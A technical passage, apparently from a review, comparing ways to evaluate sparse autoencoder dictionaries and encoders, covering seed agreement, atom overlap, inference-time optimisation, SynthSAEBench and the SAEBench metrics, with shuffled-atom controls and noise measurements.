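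Agreement fell when the SAEs had more latents or more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared on GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs with L1 penalties.

Low agreement does not prove that the atoms are wrong. A model may have far more features than an SAE has atoms, so two runs may each learn a different but correct selection of them. Many of the unshared latents that Paulo and Belrose examined were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, though its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

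Two runs can also learn atoms that span the same subspace even when no individual atoms match. Suppose one run learns two perpendicular atoms in a plane, and another learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs span the plane, but each atom is 45 degrees from its closest counterpart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that in real SAEs, atoms that did not reappear individually still spanned much the same subspaces from run to run. If the model stores something in two dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, neither pair is more correct.

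High agreement between runs does not prove the atoms are right either, because all the runs share the same data and objective. Suppose half of the inputs contain only the feature "dog", with direction d, and the other half contain both "dog" and "golden retriever", with a perpendicular direction r. All strengths are 1. The dictionary has two atoms, and the code may use only one per input. With the true atoms d and r, each input containing both features has a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.5. Replacing r with the mixture (d + r)/√2 reduces the error to zero. Every run that reaches the lowest error therefore learns the same two atoms, one of which is 45 degrees away from the feature it should represent.

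Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this kind of mixing is a general problem when L0 is too low. Their toy model had five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and one feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. When they started another SAE from that correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it mixed the co-occurring feature into the atoms for the other four. When they instead made that feature less likely to occur with the others, the atoms picked up a negative amount of it. They also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected squared error, so training moves away from it whatever the seed.

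Agreement can also come from the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Matches between those SAEs may therefore be partly due to their starting weights.

### Overlap between atoms

A dictionary whose atoms overlap little is called incoherent. Incoherence helps inference because it makes sparse codes easier to identify. If μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, a classical theorem guarantees that a code with k active atoms is unique when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This guarantee is conservative. In the five-atom dictionary from the previous section, μ is 0.5, so the theorem covers only codes with one active atom, although codes with two are also unique.

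Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average overlap instead of the largest:

c = the mean of |wᵢ · wⱼ| over all pairs of atoms.

If several atoms have absorbed the same companion feature, they share a component, which raises c. In the dog example, the overlap is 0 between the true atoms and 0.71 between the learned ones, so c detects an error that agreement between seeds would miss. In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, c was lowest for SAEs trained with the correct L0.

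For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. c rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and the SAEs just above that point were the best at sparse probing. But on one Gemma layer, c stayed almost flat over a wide range of higher L0s, and its lowest value fell somewhere in that range. They therefore recommend c mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low.

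A low c is much weaker evidence that a dictionary is right. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.03, so a random dictionary would score very well. Rotating a set of perpendicular atoms keeps every overlap at zero while moving all the atoms away from the true directions. The score is most useful for comparing dictionaries from the same training method, where a higher overlap probably indicates mixing.

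The true features may also overlap. The toy features in these experiments were perpendicular, so the correct dictionary had the lowest possible c by design. If a model gives related concepts similar directions, a dictionary with little overlap would misrepresent them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* argues that ordinary SAEs are already biased toward such dictionaries because their one-step encoders work well only when atoms are nearly perpendicular, which limits how well they can extract correlated features.

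### Reconstruction with a shared solver

Dictionary MCC and the overlap score ignore the activations that the dictionary has to explain. To include them without including the encoder, researchers can give every dictionary the same solver and the same number of active atoms, k:

error(D, k) = the average of ‖x − b − D·solver(x, D, k)‖²

If every dictionary is scored with the same sparse solver and the same limit of k atoms per input, differences in score cannot come from the encoders. But the score depends on the choice of solver and k, and using it assumes that a dictionary that reconstructs well with few atoms is closer to the features the model uses.

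Google DeepMind tried this in 2024 under the name inference-time optimisation (ITO). The team trained several SAEs on the neuron activations of a one-layer language model, each with a different L1 penalty and so a different L0. They discarded the encoders and ran gradient pursuit on each dictionary at a range of target L0s. To judge the reconstructions, they used loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

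Here "loss" is the language model's prediction loss, and "with zeros" means the activations are replaced by zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. For an SAE on GPT-2 XL in the same post, replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it to more than 10. The reconstruction therefore recovered about 97.5 per cent of the loss.

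The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. It beat the others across the range of sparsity levels, even when gradient pursuit could use only a few atoms and the competing dictionaries came from SAEs trained for that sparsity. Results were similar elsewhere in the network and in larger models. The team also tried the L0=99 SAE with its own encoder, keeping only the k largest coefficients. At 20 active atoms, it recovered more loss than an SAE trained to use about 20, so the result does not depend on gradient pursuit.

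As a baseline, gradient pursuit was run on a random dictionary of the same size, and it did very badly. No encoder could adapt to the random atoms in this test, as one can when an SAE is trained around a frozen random decoder. The baseline shows that gradient pursuit cannot produce good reconstructions from just any set of atoms, but it does not show that the score can distinguish a correct dictionary from one that has adapted to the data in the wrong way.

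ITO also recovered more loss than the original encoders at the same L0. This result is harder to interpret than the comparison between dictionaries, because encoders often output many small coefficients that raise L0 without helping the reconstruction, while gradient pursuit rarely uses an atom weakly. For one feature of an SAE with an L0 of about 40, the encoder and ITO agreed on strong activations, but their weak ones barely correlated. The team didn't know whether the weak activations were noise or real signals that the two methods detected differently.

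A reader suggested in the comments that ITO had mostly relearned the encoder, with "extra uninterpretable hacks for low activation levels" that happened to improve the reconstruction. If so, setting all activations below a small threshold to zero for both methods should remove ITO's advantage. The Google DeepMind team disagreed. They had already tried optimising only the coefficients of atoms the encoder chose, and separately tried rescaling the encoder's coefficients to undo shrinkage. Gradient pursuit beat both, which suggests that some of its advantage came from choosing different atoms. The team added that a threshold would probably make little difference, since gradient pursuit tends to give the atoms it chooses large coefficients.

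The reply answers the narrow claim about small activations but reports no result for the threshold test. It also doesn't establish whether the atoms that gradient pursuit chose were the ones actually present. The team looked at some examples by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability, but had not done a systematic blind comparison.

### When the true dictionary reconstructs worse

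Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also concluded that the L0 of many SAEs is too low. Public SAEs often have an L0 below 100, even for large models, while their tests on Gemma and Llama suggested about 200. Google DeepMind's figure of 99 came from a much smaller model, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both studies support a higher L0 than was common.

Their toy experiments also show that scoring dictionaries by reconstruction can rank the true dictionary below a trained one. In the model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE built from the true directions and limited to the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true one.

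A better solver would not have rescued the true dictionary. Its atoms are perpendicular, so keeping the largest inner products already gives the best code of a given size. The wrong dictionary simply reconstructs better when the code has room for fewer atoms than there are active features. The dog example shows the same conflict between scores:

| Score | True atoms, d and r | Learned atoms, d and (d + r)/√2 |
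|---|---|---|
| Dictionary MCC | 1 | 0.85 |
| Overlap between the atoms | 0 | 0.71 |
| Average squared error, one active atom | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average squared error, two active atoms | 0 | 0 |

A shared solver therefore compares dictionaries' reconstruction fairly, but at a low L0 the dictionary with the lower error can have worse features. Nobody knows the true L0 in a real model, so a result that holds at many values of k is more convincing than one at a single value. Testing many values still would not help in the dog example, where the true atoms never do better than the learned ones.

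The toy model and Google DeepMind's study support similar advice, but their results partly conflict. In the toy model, training with a low L0 produced a dictionary that was wrong but very good at reconstructing with few atoms. In the one-layer language model, dictionaries trained with a low L0 were worse even at that. The training methods may explain the difference. The toy SAEs used BatchTopK, which minimises squared error directly at the chosen L0. Google DeepMind's SAEs reached a low L0 through a large L1 penalty, which also shrinks the coefficients and so changes the errors used to train the atoms. Running the same solver on BatchTopK dictionaries trained at several L0s would help test this.

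Training with too high an L0 also seems to do less lasting damage than training with too low an L0. In the toy model, SAEs trained with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct atoms, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every atom. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 during training from 20 to the correct value of 11, the SAE learned the true features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many atoms stayed wrong. This fits Google DeepMind's suggestion to train with a high L0 and reduce the number of active atoms afterwards.

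### Could a solver reward directions the network does not use?

The main objection to scoring dictionaries with a solver is that a powerful solver may get good results from directions the network doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues had this concern in 2023 when they chose SAEs over iterative methods, which they thought might be "too strong". They pointed out that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so the network is certainly not doing it, whereas an SAE encoder resembles the network's MLP layers.

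Google DeepMind called this an important concern but thought ITO much less vulnerable to it than classical dictionary learning. In ITO, the solver only computes codes for a dictionary that an SAE has already learned, so it has no influence on which directions the dictionary contains. This argument works well for a single dictionary but is weaker when researchers use the score to choose among many, since they may select the one whose atoms best suit the solver and so let the solver influence which directions they end up with.

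O'Neill and colleagues disagree that inference should be limited to a simple encoder. They consider one linear map and a nonlinearity too restrictive because a transformer's activations come from several rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. But this argument is mainly about how the network produces its features, whereas Bricken and colleagues were concerned with how the network uses them. The next MLP layer applies a linear map and a nonlinearity to an activation, much as an SAE's encoder does. Several later layers together could still carry out a more complicated readout, so the right limit is probably somewhere between a single encoder and an unrestricted solver. In a comment on its own post, Google DeepMind noted the lack of empirical evidence either way.

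Loss recovered is of limited help here. It tests whether the network still works when the reconstruction replaces its activation. Because the network receives only the sum of the atoms, two dictionaries that produce the same sum get the same score, even if they divide it into different atoms.

Steering with a single atom is a more direct test. Google DeepMind did this with GPT-2 XL, starting from an existing steering vector that made the model's text angrier, which was the difference between its activations for "Anger" and "Calm". In an SAE trained on the same layer, the latent that fired most strongly on the end of "Anger" clearly represented anger, although it supplied only 16 per cent of the total activation. Adding its atom alone produced more angry text than the original vector did, for the same damage to the model's predictions.

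The same approach had mixed results for a vector that made the model talk about weddings. Steering with only the atoms that looked relevant worked much less well than steering with the original vector. Such tests still rely on the encoder to find candidate atoms. They can show that a network responds to a direction, but not that the network normally uses that direction to represent the concept. If an atom is a mixture of correlated features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn, adding it may produce combinations of features that never occur in ordinary text.

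### A synthetic test at a realistic size

SynthSAEBench tests the objection on synthetic data whose true features are known. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each input. Individual features are active on between 0.05 and 40 per cent of inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the overlap between features to resemble what they would expect if a model the size of Gemma-2-2B had a billion features.

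The program first draws a set of correlated random numbers and activates the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. It then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees with four branches at each level. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and at most one of the four features under a parent can be active at a time. A child's strength also scales with its parent's. Finally, the program multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant offset, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by design.

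Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million of these activations, at L0s from 15 to 45 and with five seeds for each setting. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow to hold every feature. The benchmark scores the whole SAE by explained variance, the atoms by dictionary MCC, and the codes by firing F1. F1 is computed by matching each latent to the true feature whose direction is closest to the latent's atom, so a bad atom can lower this score too.

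Matryoshka SAEs had the best dictionary MCC (0.78) and firing F1 (peaking at about 0.88), despite poor explained variance. MP-SAEs, which use matching pursuit as their encoder, had the best explained variance but poor scores for both atoms and firing. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were close to each other and in between on most measures. Someone choosing an SAE by explained variance alone would have picked the MP-SAE over the Matryoshka SAE, which recovered the features best.

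Linear probes reached a firing F1 of 0.974, and no SAE came close. Each probe is a classifier trained with the true labels for one of the 4,096 most common features. A probe uses a single weighted sum and a threshold, so detecting most of these features accurately did not require an iterative solver.

The ranking mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features or the depth of the hierarchy. One exception was that standard L1 SAEs had the best dictionary MCC when each feature's strength varied much more between inputs. More importantly for separate scoring, this change improved dictionary MCC for every SAE while lowering firing F1. Occasional strong activations made the directions easier to learn, but weak activations became harder to tell apart from interference.

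### How matching pursuit gains from interference

To find out why MP-SAEs reconstructed so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same and every SAE's L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As the overlap increased, explained variance rose for the MP-SAE and fell for every other type of SAE. But the MP-SAE's dictionary MCC and firing F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs use the noise from superposition to improve their reconstructions without learning the true features.

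The geometry makes this explanation plausible. If an atom has a cosine similarity of c with the residual, one step of matching pursuit removes a share c² of the residual's squared length. Among 4,096 random atoms, the best match to any given residual has a similarity of about 0.24 in 256 dimensions and 0.10 in 1,536. A step with an irrelevant atom can therefore remove nearly 6 per cent of the squared error in the smaller space but only 1 per cent in the larger one. Matching pursuit searches the whole dictionary again after every step, so it can exploit such accidental matches repeatedly, and training can then adjust the atoms to make them more useful for this.

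This result supports the objection about powerful solvers, because it shows that a dictionary can score very well with a solver while its atoms match the true features poorly. An MP-SAE has no separate encoder, so its explained variance is exactly the score its dictionary gets from matching pursuit. But its dictionary was also trained with matching pursuit, and ITO deliberately avoids training the dictionary with the solver. The benchmark scored the other SAEs with their own encoders, so it does not show whether matching pursuit would have ranked their dictionaries correctly.

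The same split between reconstruction and features appears in language models. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0s of 85 and 265. The MP-SAEs did worse at sparse probing and had much more feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate because a more specific latent has taken over its role. A mixed atom such as (d + r)/√2 causes absorption because it represents the dog and the retriever together, leaving nothing for the "dog" latent to add. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the worst reconstruction. Chanin did only a few training runs and did not consider them a rigorous study.

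More inference is not always harmful. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin had an AI agent search for better SAEs on SynthSAEBench. The best design was a Matryoshka SAE whose encoder refined its first estimate with a few steps based on LISTA. Together with changes to training, this raised firing F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the probes. Dictionary MCC rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. Using more than three iterations, or training separate weights for each one, tended to increase explained variance but make the latents follow the true features less closely.

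The latents in the best design therefore fired at nearly the right times, but their atoms were still noticeably off. To find the limit, Chanin gave a dictionary of 4,096 atoms the true coefficients and trained only the atoms, which reached a dictionary MCC of about 0.87. The atoms were imperfect despite the perfect codes because some features had no atoms of their own. Suppose "dog" has four breeds with perpendicular directions, each present in a quarter of the inputs with dogs and as strong as "dog" itself. If the dictionary has no atoms for the breeds, the squared error is lowest when the "dog" atom includes a quarter of each breed's direction. The atom's similarity to the true "dog" direction is then only 0.89, even though its coefficients are exactly right.

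Chanin suspected that the agent had partly tuned its design to this one synthetic model. On language models, the new encoder failed at the step size that had worked best on synthetic data, and with smaller steps the results were too noisy to show whether it helped.

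## Which part does each current benchmark metric measure?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. It reports results from eight evaluations of more than 200 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. Matryoshka SAEs might have better atoms, better codes or both, and the scores can distinguish these explanations only if some metrics depend on the atoms alone or the codes alone.

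The atoms cannot affect a metric that is computed only from the code. If you gave each latent another latent's atom and left the encoder unchanged, the metric would stay the same.

### Reconstruction metrics

Explained variance and loss recovered both measure the quality of the reconstruction, so faults in either the dictionary or the inference can lower them. Loss recovered also depends on how sensitive the model's later layers are to the particular reconstruction error.

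A high score is not conclusive either. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory use a separate atom for each activation, reconstructing every one perfectly with one active latent, and still explain nothing.

### Metrics that stop at the code

SAEBench's sparse probing covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying the language of a text or the profession in a biography. For each task, the benchmark encodes 4,000 training texts and averages each latent's coefficient over the tokens. It picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a logistic regression on those k averages, and measures its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. The main results use k = 1. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and chooses the classifier's regularisation strength by cross-validation.

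The probing calculation doesn't use the atoms. Some faults in the code also hardly affect the result, because the logistic regression sets its own scale and threshold. For example, if an encoder halves all of a latent's coefficients, accuracy should barely change. This may help explain why ReLU SAEs, which suffer from shrinkage, did best at single-latent probing when L0 was above 200, despite having the worst loss recovered of all the types tested.

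A low probing score can mean that a latent fires on the wrong inputs, that the concept is spread over more than the k latents the probe uses, or that the SAE has no latent for the concept. Comparing the score with that of an ordinary probe, which uses the whole activation, doesn't show which explanation is right. Sam Marks, a co-author of SAEBench, argued in an online exchange that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than ordinary ones.

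Automated interpretability also evaluates only the code. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, with the activating tokens marked. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the latent. Ten are chosen at random, and four are chosen from texts that activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. If none of the random texts activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

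A low score can mean that the latent fires on unrelated things, that the description is poor, or that the feature is hard to put into words. Other versions of the test involve the atoms. In O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison, for example, the explanations drew partly on each feature's effect on the model's predictions, which depends on its atom.

### Metrics that multiply coefficients by atoms

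Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test whether setting a few latents to zero removes one concept and leaves others intact. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, which automated an earlier method that relied on human judgement.

In SCR, a classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. The evaluation then sets the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

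SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

TPP uses several classes, such as five professions, with a classifier for each. It ablates the latents for one class at a time:

TPP = average loss of accuracy for the ablated class − average loss for the other classes

Both evaluations add the SAE's original reconstruction error back after the ablation. Since x = Dz + b + error, everything outside the set of ablated latents cancels, and the edited activation is

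x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the ablated latents.

Ablating latents with coefficients zᵢ and atoms dᵢ changes the output of a linear classifier with weights w by −Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ). Suppose ablating one latent should remove 1 unit of the gender signal but removes only 0.5. The atom could be correct and the coefficient half the right size, or the coefficient could be correct and the atom 60 degrees away from the classifier's direction. SCR gives the same score in both cases. The score can also be low because the concept is spread over more latents than the evaluation ablates.

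RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The evaluation encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which of Paris's coefficients to replace with Tokyo's. It then decodes the mixed code and lets the model continue from the result. The final score, called disentanglement, averages a cause score for changing the intended fact and an isolation score for preserving the others.

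RAVEL does not add the reconstruction error back, because doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02. All the active latents therefore affect the result, including those the mask does not change. A low score can come from poor reconstruction, latents that combine several facts, or a badly trained mask.

The absorption metric uses the first letters of words to measure how far specific latents take over the role of a general one. SAEBench trains a probe for each letter on the model's activations and treats its direction, p, as the true one. It uses sparse probing to find the SAE's main latents for that letter, then measures how much of the letter's direction comes from them and how much from other latents:

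absorption = O / (M + O)

Here M is the sum of zᵢ(dᵢ · p) over the main latents, and O is the same sum over the other latents that contribute positively. For example, on the word "short", if the "starts with S" latent contributes 2 and a latent for "short" contributes 6, absorption is 6/8, or 0.75. Inputs where the main latents account for the whole signal count as zero. SAEBench reports one minus the average, so a higher score is better.

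Every term in the absorption score multiplies a coefficient by an atom's overlap with the probe, so the score depends on both the inference and the dictionary. A 2024 post by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, also called *SAEBench*, described a beta version that counted a latent as absorbing only if it supplied at least 40 per cent of the signal. The published version removed that threshold to detect partial absorption, so small accidental overlaps between atoms and the probe can also count.

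Good absorption scores can be misleading too. In the beta version, ReLU SAEs seemed to have little absorption, but after Karvonen and colleagues improved the SAEs' training, the ReLU SAEs had the most. The team believes the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

The unlearning evaluation tests whether dangerous biological knowledge can be removed by editing latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text. It sets these latents to a large negative value wherever they fire. The result depends on both the encoder, which determines where the edit happens, and the atoms, which determine its effect. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings and, among those that preserve at least 99 per cent of accuracy on unrelated subjects, reports the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions. Poor unlearning may mean that the latents fire in the wrong places,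 that the atoms affect other knowledge, or that none of the 16 settings suited the SAE.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, tests a latent's encoder and its atom in different tasks. The concept detection task uses the latent's activation, which depends on the encoder, to decide whether a concept is present. The steering task uses only the atom, at a strength the researcher sets.

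SAEs were not competitive at steering or concept detection. Prompting was the best way to steer the model. One of the best detectors was difference-in-means, which uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

A latent that steers well but detects badly probably has a good atom and a poor encoder row. Steering doesn't test the atom alone, however, because researchers usually choose the latent from a description of when it fires. If the description is wrong, steering can fail even though the SAE has a suitable atom elsewhere in its dictionary.

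The table puts the metrics side by side. For absorption, a low score means SAEBench's reversed score, so it indicates more absorption.

| Metric | Calculation | Uses the encoder? | Uses the decoder? | Possible causes of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Squared error of the reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Wrong or missing atoms; wrong support or coefficients |
| Loss recovered | Model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Yes | Yes | The same, or an error that later layers are sensitive to |
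| Sparse probing and sae-probes | Accuracy of a classifier on k latents | Yes | No | Wrong firings; a concept split over many latents; no latent for it |
| Automated interpretability | Accuracy of a judge predicting when a latent fires | Yes | No | Mixed firings; a poor description; a feature that is hard to describe |
| SCR | Bias removed from a classifier by ablation | Yes | Yes | Wrong coefficients or atoms; wrong latents or number of latents |
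| TPP | Damage to one classifier minus damage to the others | Yes | Yes | The same |
| RAVEL | Success at changing one fact but not others | Yes | Yes | Poor reconstruction; entangled latents; a poor mask |
| Absorption | Share of a known direction supplied by unexpected latents | Yes | Yes | Main latent not firing; mixed atoms; accidental overlap |
| Unlearning | Loss of targeted knowledge after clamping latents | Yes | Yes | Wrong firings; atoms with side effects; unsuitable settings |
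| AxBench detection | Accuracy of a latent's activation as a detector | Yes | No | Wrong firings; wrong latent chosen |
| AxBench steering | Effect of adding an atom | Only for choosing the latent | Yes | Wrong atom; wrong latent or strength chosen |

No main score in SAEBench's eight evaluations uses the dictionary alone. The closest measure is the maximum cosine similarity between latents, an extra statistic in the reconstruction evaluation that resembles the overlap measures in the previous section.

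### What happens when the atoms are shuffled

David Chanin, another co-author of SAEBench, tested the distinction directly in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). For the first control, Chanin shuffled the atoms of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and left the encoder unchanged. The second control had random weights and a firing threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original. Each score below is an average of three runs on a reduced version of the benchmark.

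| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled atoms | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the scores on the three metrics that are computed from the code alone, even though the shuffled SAE adds the wrong direction for almost every latent that fires and its reconstructions would therefore be useless.

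SCR and RAVEL fell to the level of the random SAE. This result shows that RAVEL disentanglement needs both parts, although Chanin's appendices list it as an encoder-only metric. TPP also fell, but that drop is less certain because its original score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs.

The random SAE also shows that some metrics have high baselines. Its sparse probing score was 0.744, which could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result. Its interpretability score was 0.694, about what a judge that always answered "no" would get.

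Shuffling breaks the pairing between coefficients and atoms but leaves the set of atoms unchanged, so the shuffled SAE has the same dictionary MCC as the original. The control therefore shows which metrics depend on the pairing, but not how much a worse set of atoms would degrade them. Replacing the atoms with random directions would test this, though the code-only metrics would again stay the same.

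Sparse probing can still depend on the dictionary indirectly, since poor atoms may lead to a poor encoder during training. This dependence is more direct when a solver uses the dictionary to compute the codes. For example, the SAE Bench software accepts any object with encode() and decode() functions, so encode() can run matching pursuit on the atoms.

### Do the scores follow the true features?

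Chanin also compared synthetic versions of three of the metrics (sparse probing, TPP and SCR) with dictionary MCC and firing F1 on SynthSAEBench data. He used 35 SAEs, covering five types at seven levels of L0. He could not include automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model.

The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs. A value of 1 means the metric ranks them in the same order as the true score, and −1 means the reverse order.

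| Metric | Correlation with dictionary MCC | Correlation with firing F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing for single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
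| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing doesn't use the atoms, yet its scores track dictionary MCC more closely than they track firing F1. Chanin attributes this to the classifier setting its own threshold, which makes probing tolerant of latents that fire too often. Firing F1 penalises such latents and falls at high L0 for most types of SAE, while dictionary MCC stays level or rises slightly.

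Sparse probing scores correlate with dictionary MCC because SAEs with good atoms tend to have informative encoders, but sparse probing does not measure the dictionary. If the atoms of all 35 SAEs were replaced with random directions, dictionary MCC would fall sharply and the probing scores would not change. The correlation is most useful for comparing ordinary SAEs and least useful when a method changes only the dictionary or only the encoder.

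Sparse probing also distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. Probes using 16 latents identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy on almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' dictionary MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR failed a simpler check, which was whether a perfect SAE would outscore trained ones. Chanin built the perfect SAE using the 4,096 most common true directions as atoms, with exactly correct codes. When the evaluation ablated 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for a feature. Ablating ten would then also remove nine others, some of which the classifier may need. This might also explain why SCR's correlation with the true features turns negative when the evaluation ablates 50 latents or more.

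SCR's correlation with dictionary MCC also changed with the synthetic data. It was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, but −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one random seed, so the exact values are uncertain.

TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation with dictionary MCC on features common enough for the SAEs to learn, but a correlation of +0.42 on rarer features that the SAEs were too narrow to represent. Chanin had included the rarer features as a negative control, expecting no correlation, and suspects that TPP partly measures how common and rare features mix. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that TPP scores were higher for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B than for SAEs trained on the real model. They warned against comparing the two because the classifiers start from a lower accuracy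 on the random model.

### How noisy the scores are

A metric can use the right parts of an SAE and still be too noisy to compare two SAEs. To measure the noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one fixed Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column shows the smallest score difference that distinguishes two SAEs with 95 per cent confidence when each is evaluated once.

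| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

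For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Some of the noise in automated interpretability scores comes from choosing 1,000 latents at random. Testing the same latents every time cut the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002.

RAVEL's noise is low because the errors in its cause and isolation scores almost cancel. The two scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average varies by only 0.001. Presumably a mask that replaces more coefficients changes the intended fact more often but also disturbs more of the other facts.

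SCR and TPP have a more serious problem, because longer training can lower them. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them repeatedly during training. With 50 or more ablated latents, both metrics fell over training for all four SAEs. With 10 ablated latents, TPP rose slightly for all four, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had found that many SAEBench metrics reached most of their final value within 50 million tokens and then improved slowly, but their runs stopped at 500 million.

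The falling score and the result for the perfect SAE together give researchers little reason to use SCR as a measure of overall quality. A falling score does not prove that the metric is wrong, since some property of an SAE could get worse with training.

Chanin's hardest test compared four nearly identical variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each variant with three seeds, then divided the variation in each score into differences between variants, seeds and checkpoints. If the scores were pure noise, variants would account for more than 20 per cent of the total variation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

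Only seven of 34 metrics passed that level:

- mean squared error, explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, which use both parts
- the share of latents that ever fire, which uses only the encoder
- sae-probes with one latent and with five, which use only the encoder
- RAVEL disentanglement, which uses both parts.

On nine metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different variant scored best for each training seed. If the winners were random, this would happen 38 per cent of the time for any one metric. Different metrics' rankings of these SAEs also hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.08. The average was 0.44 for the four SAEs in the longer training runs, which differed much more from one another.

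### Why less noise would not separate the parts

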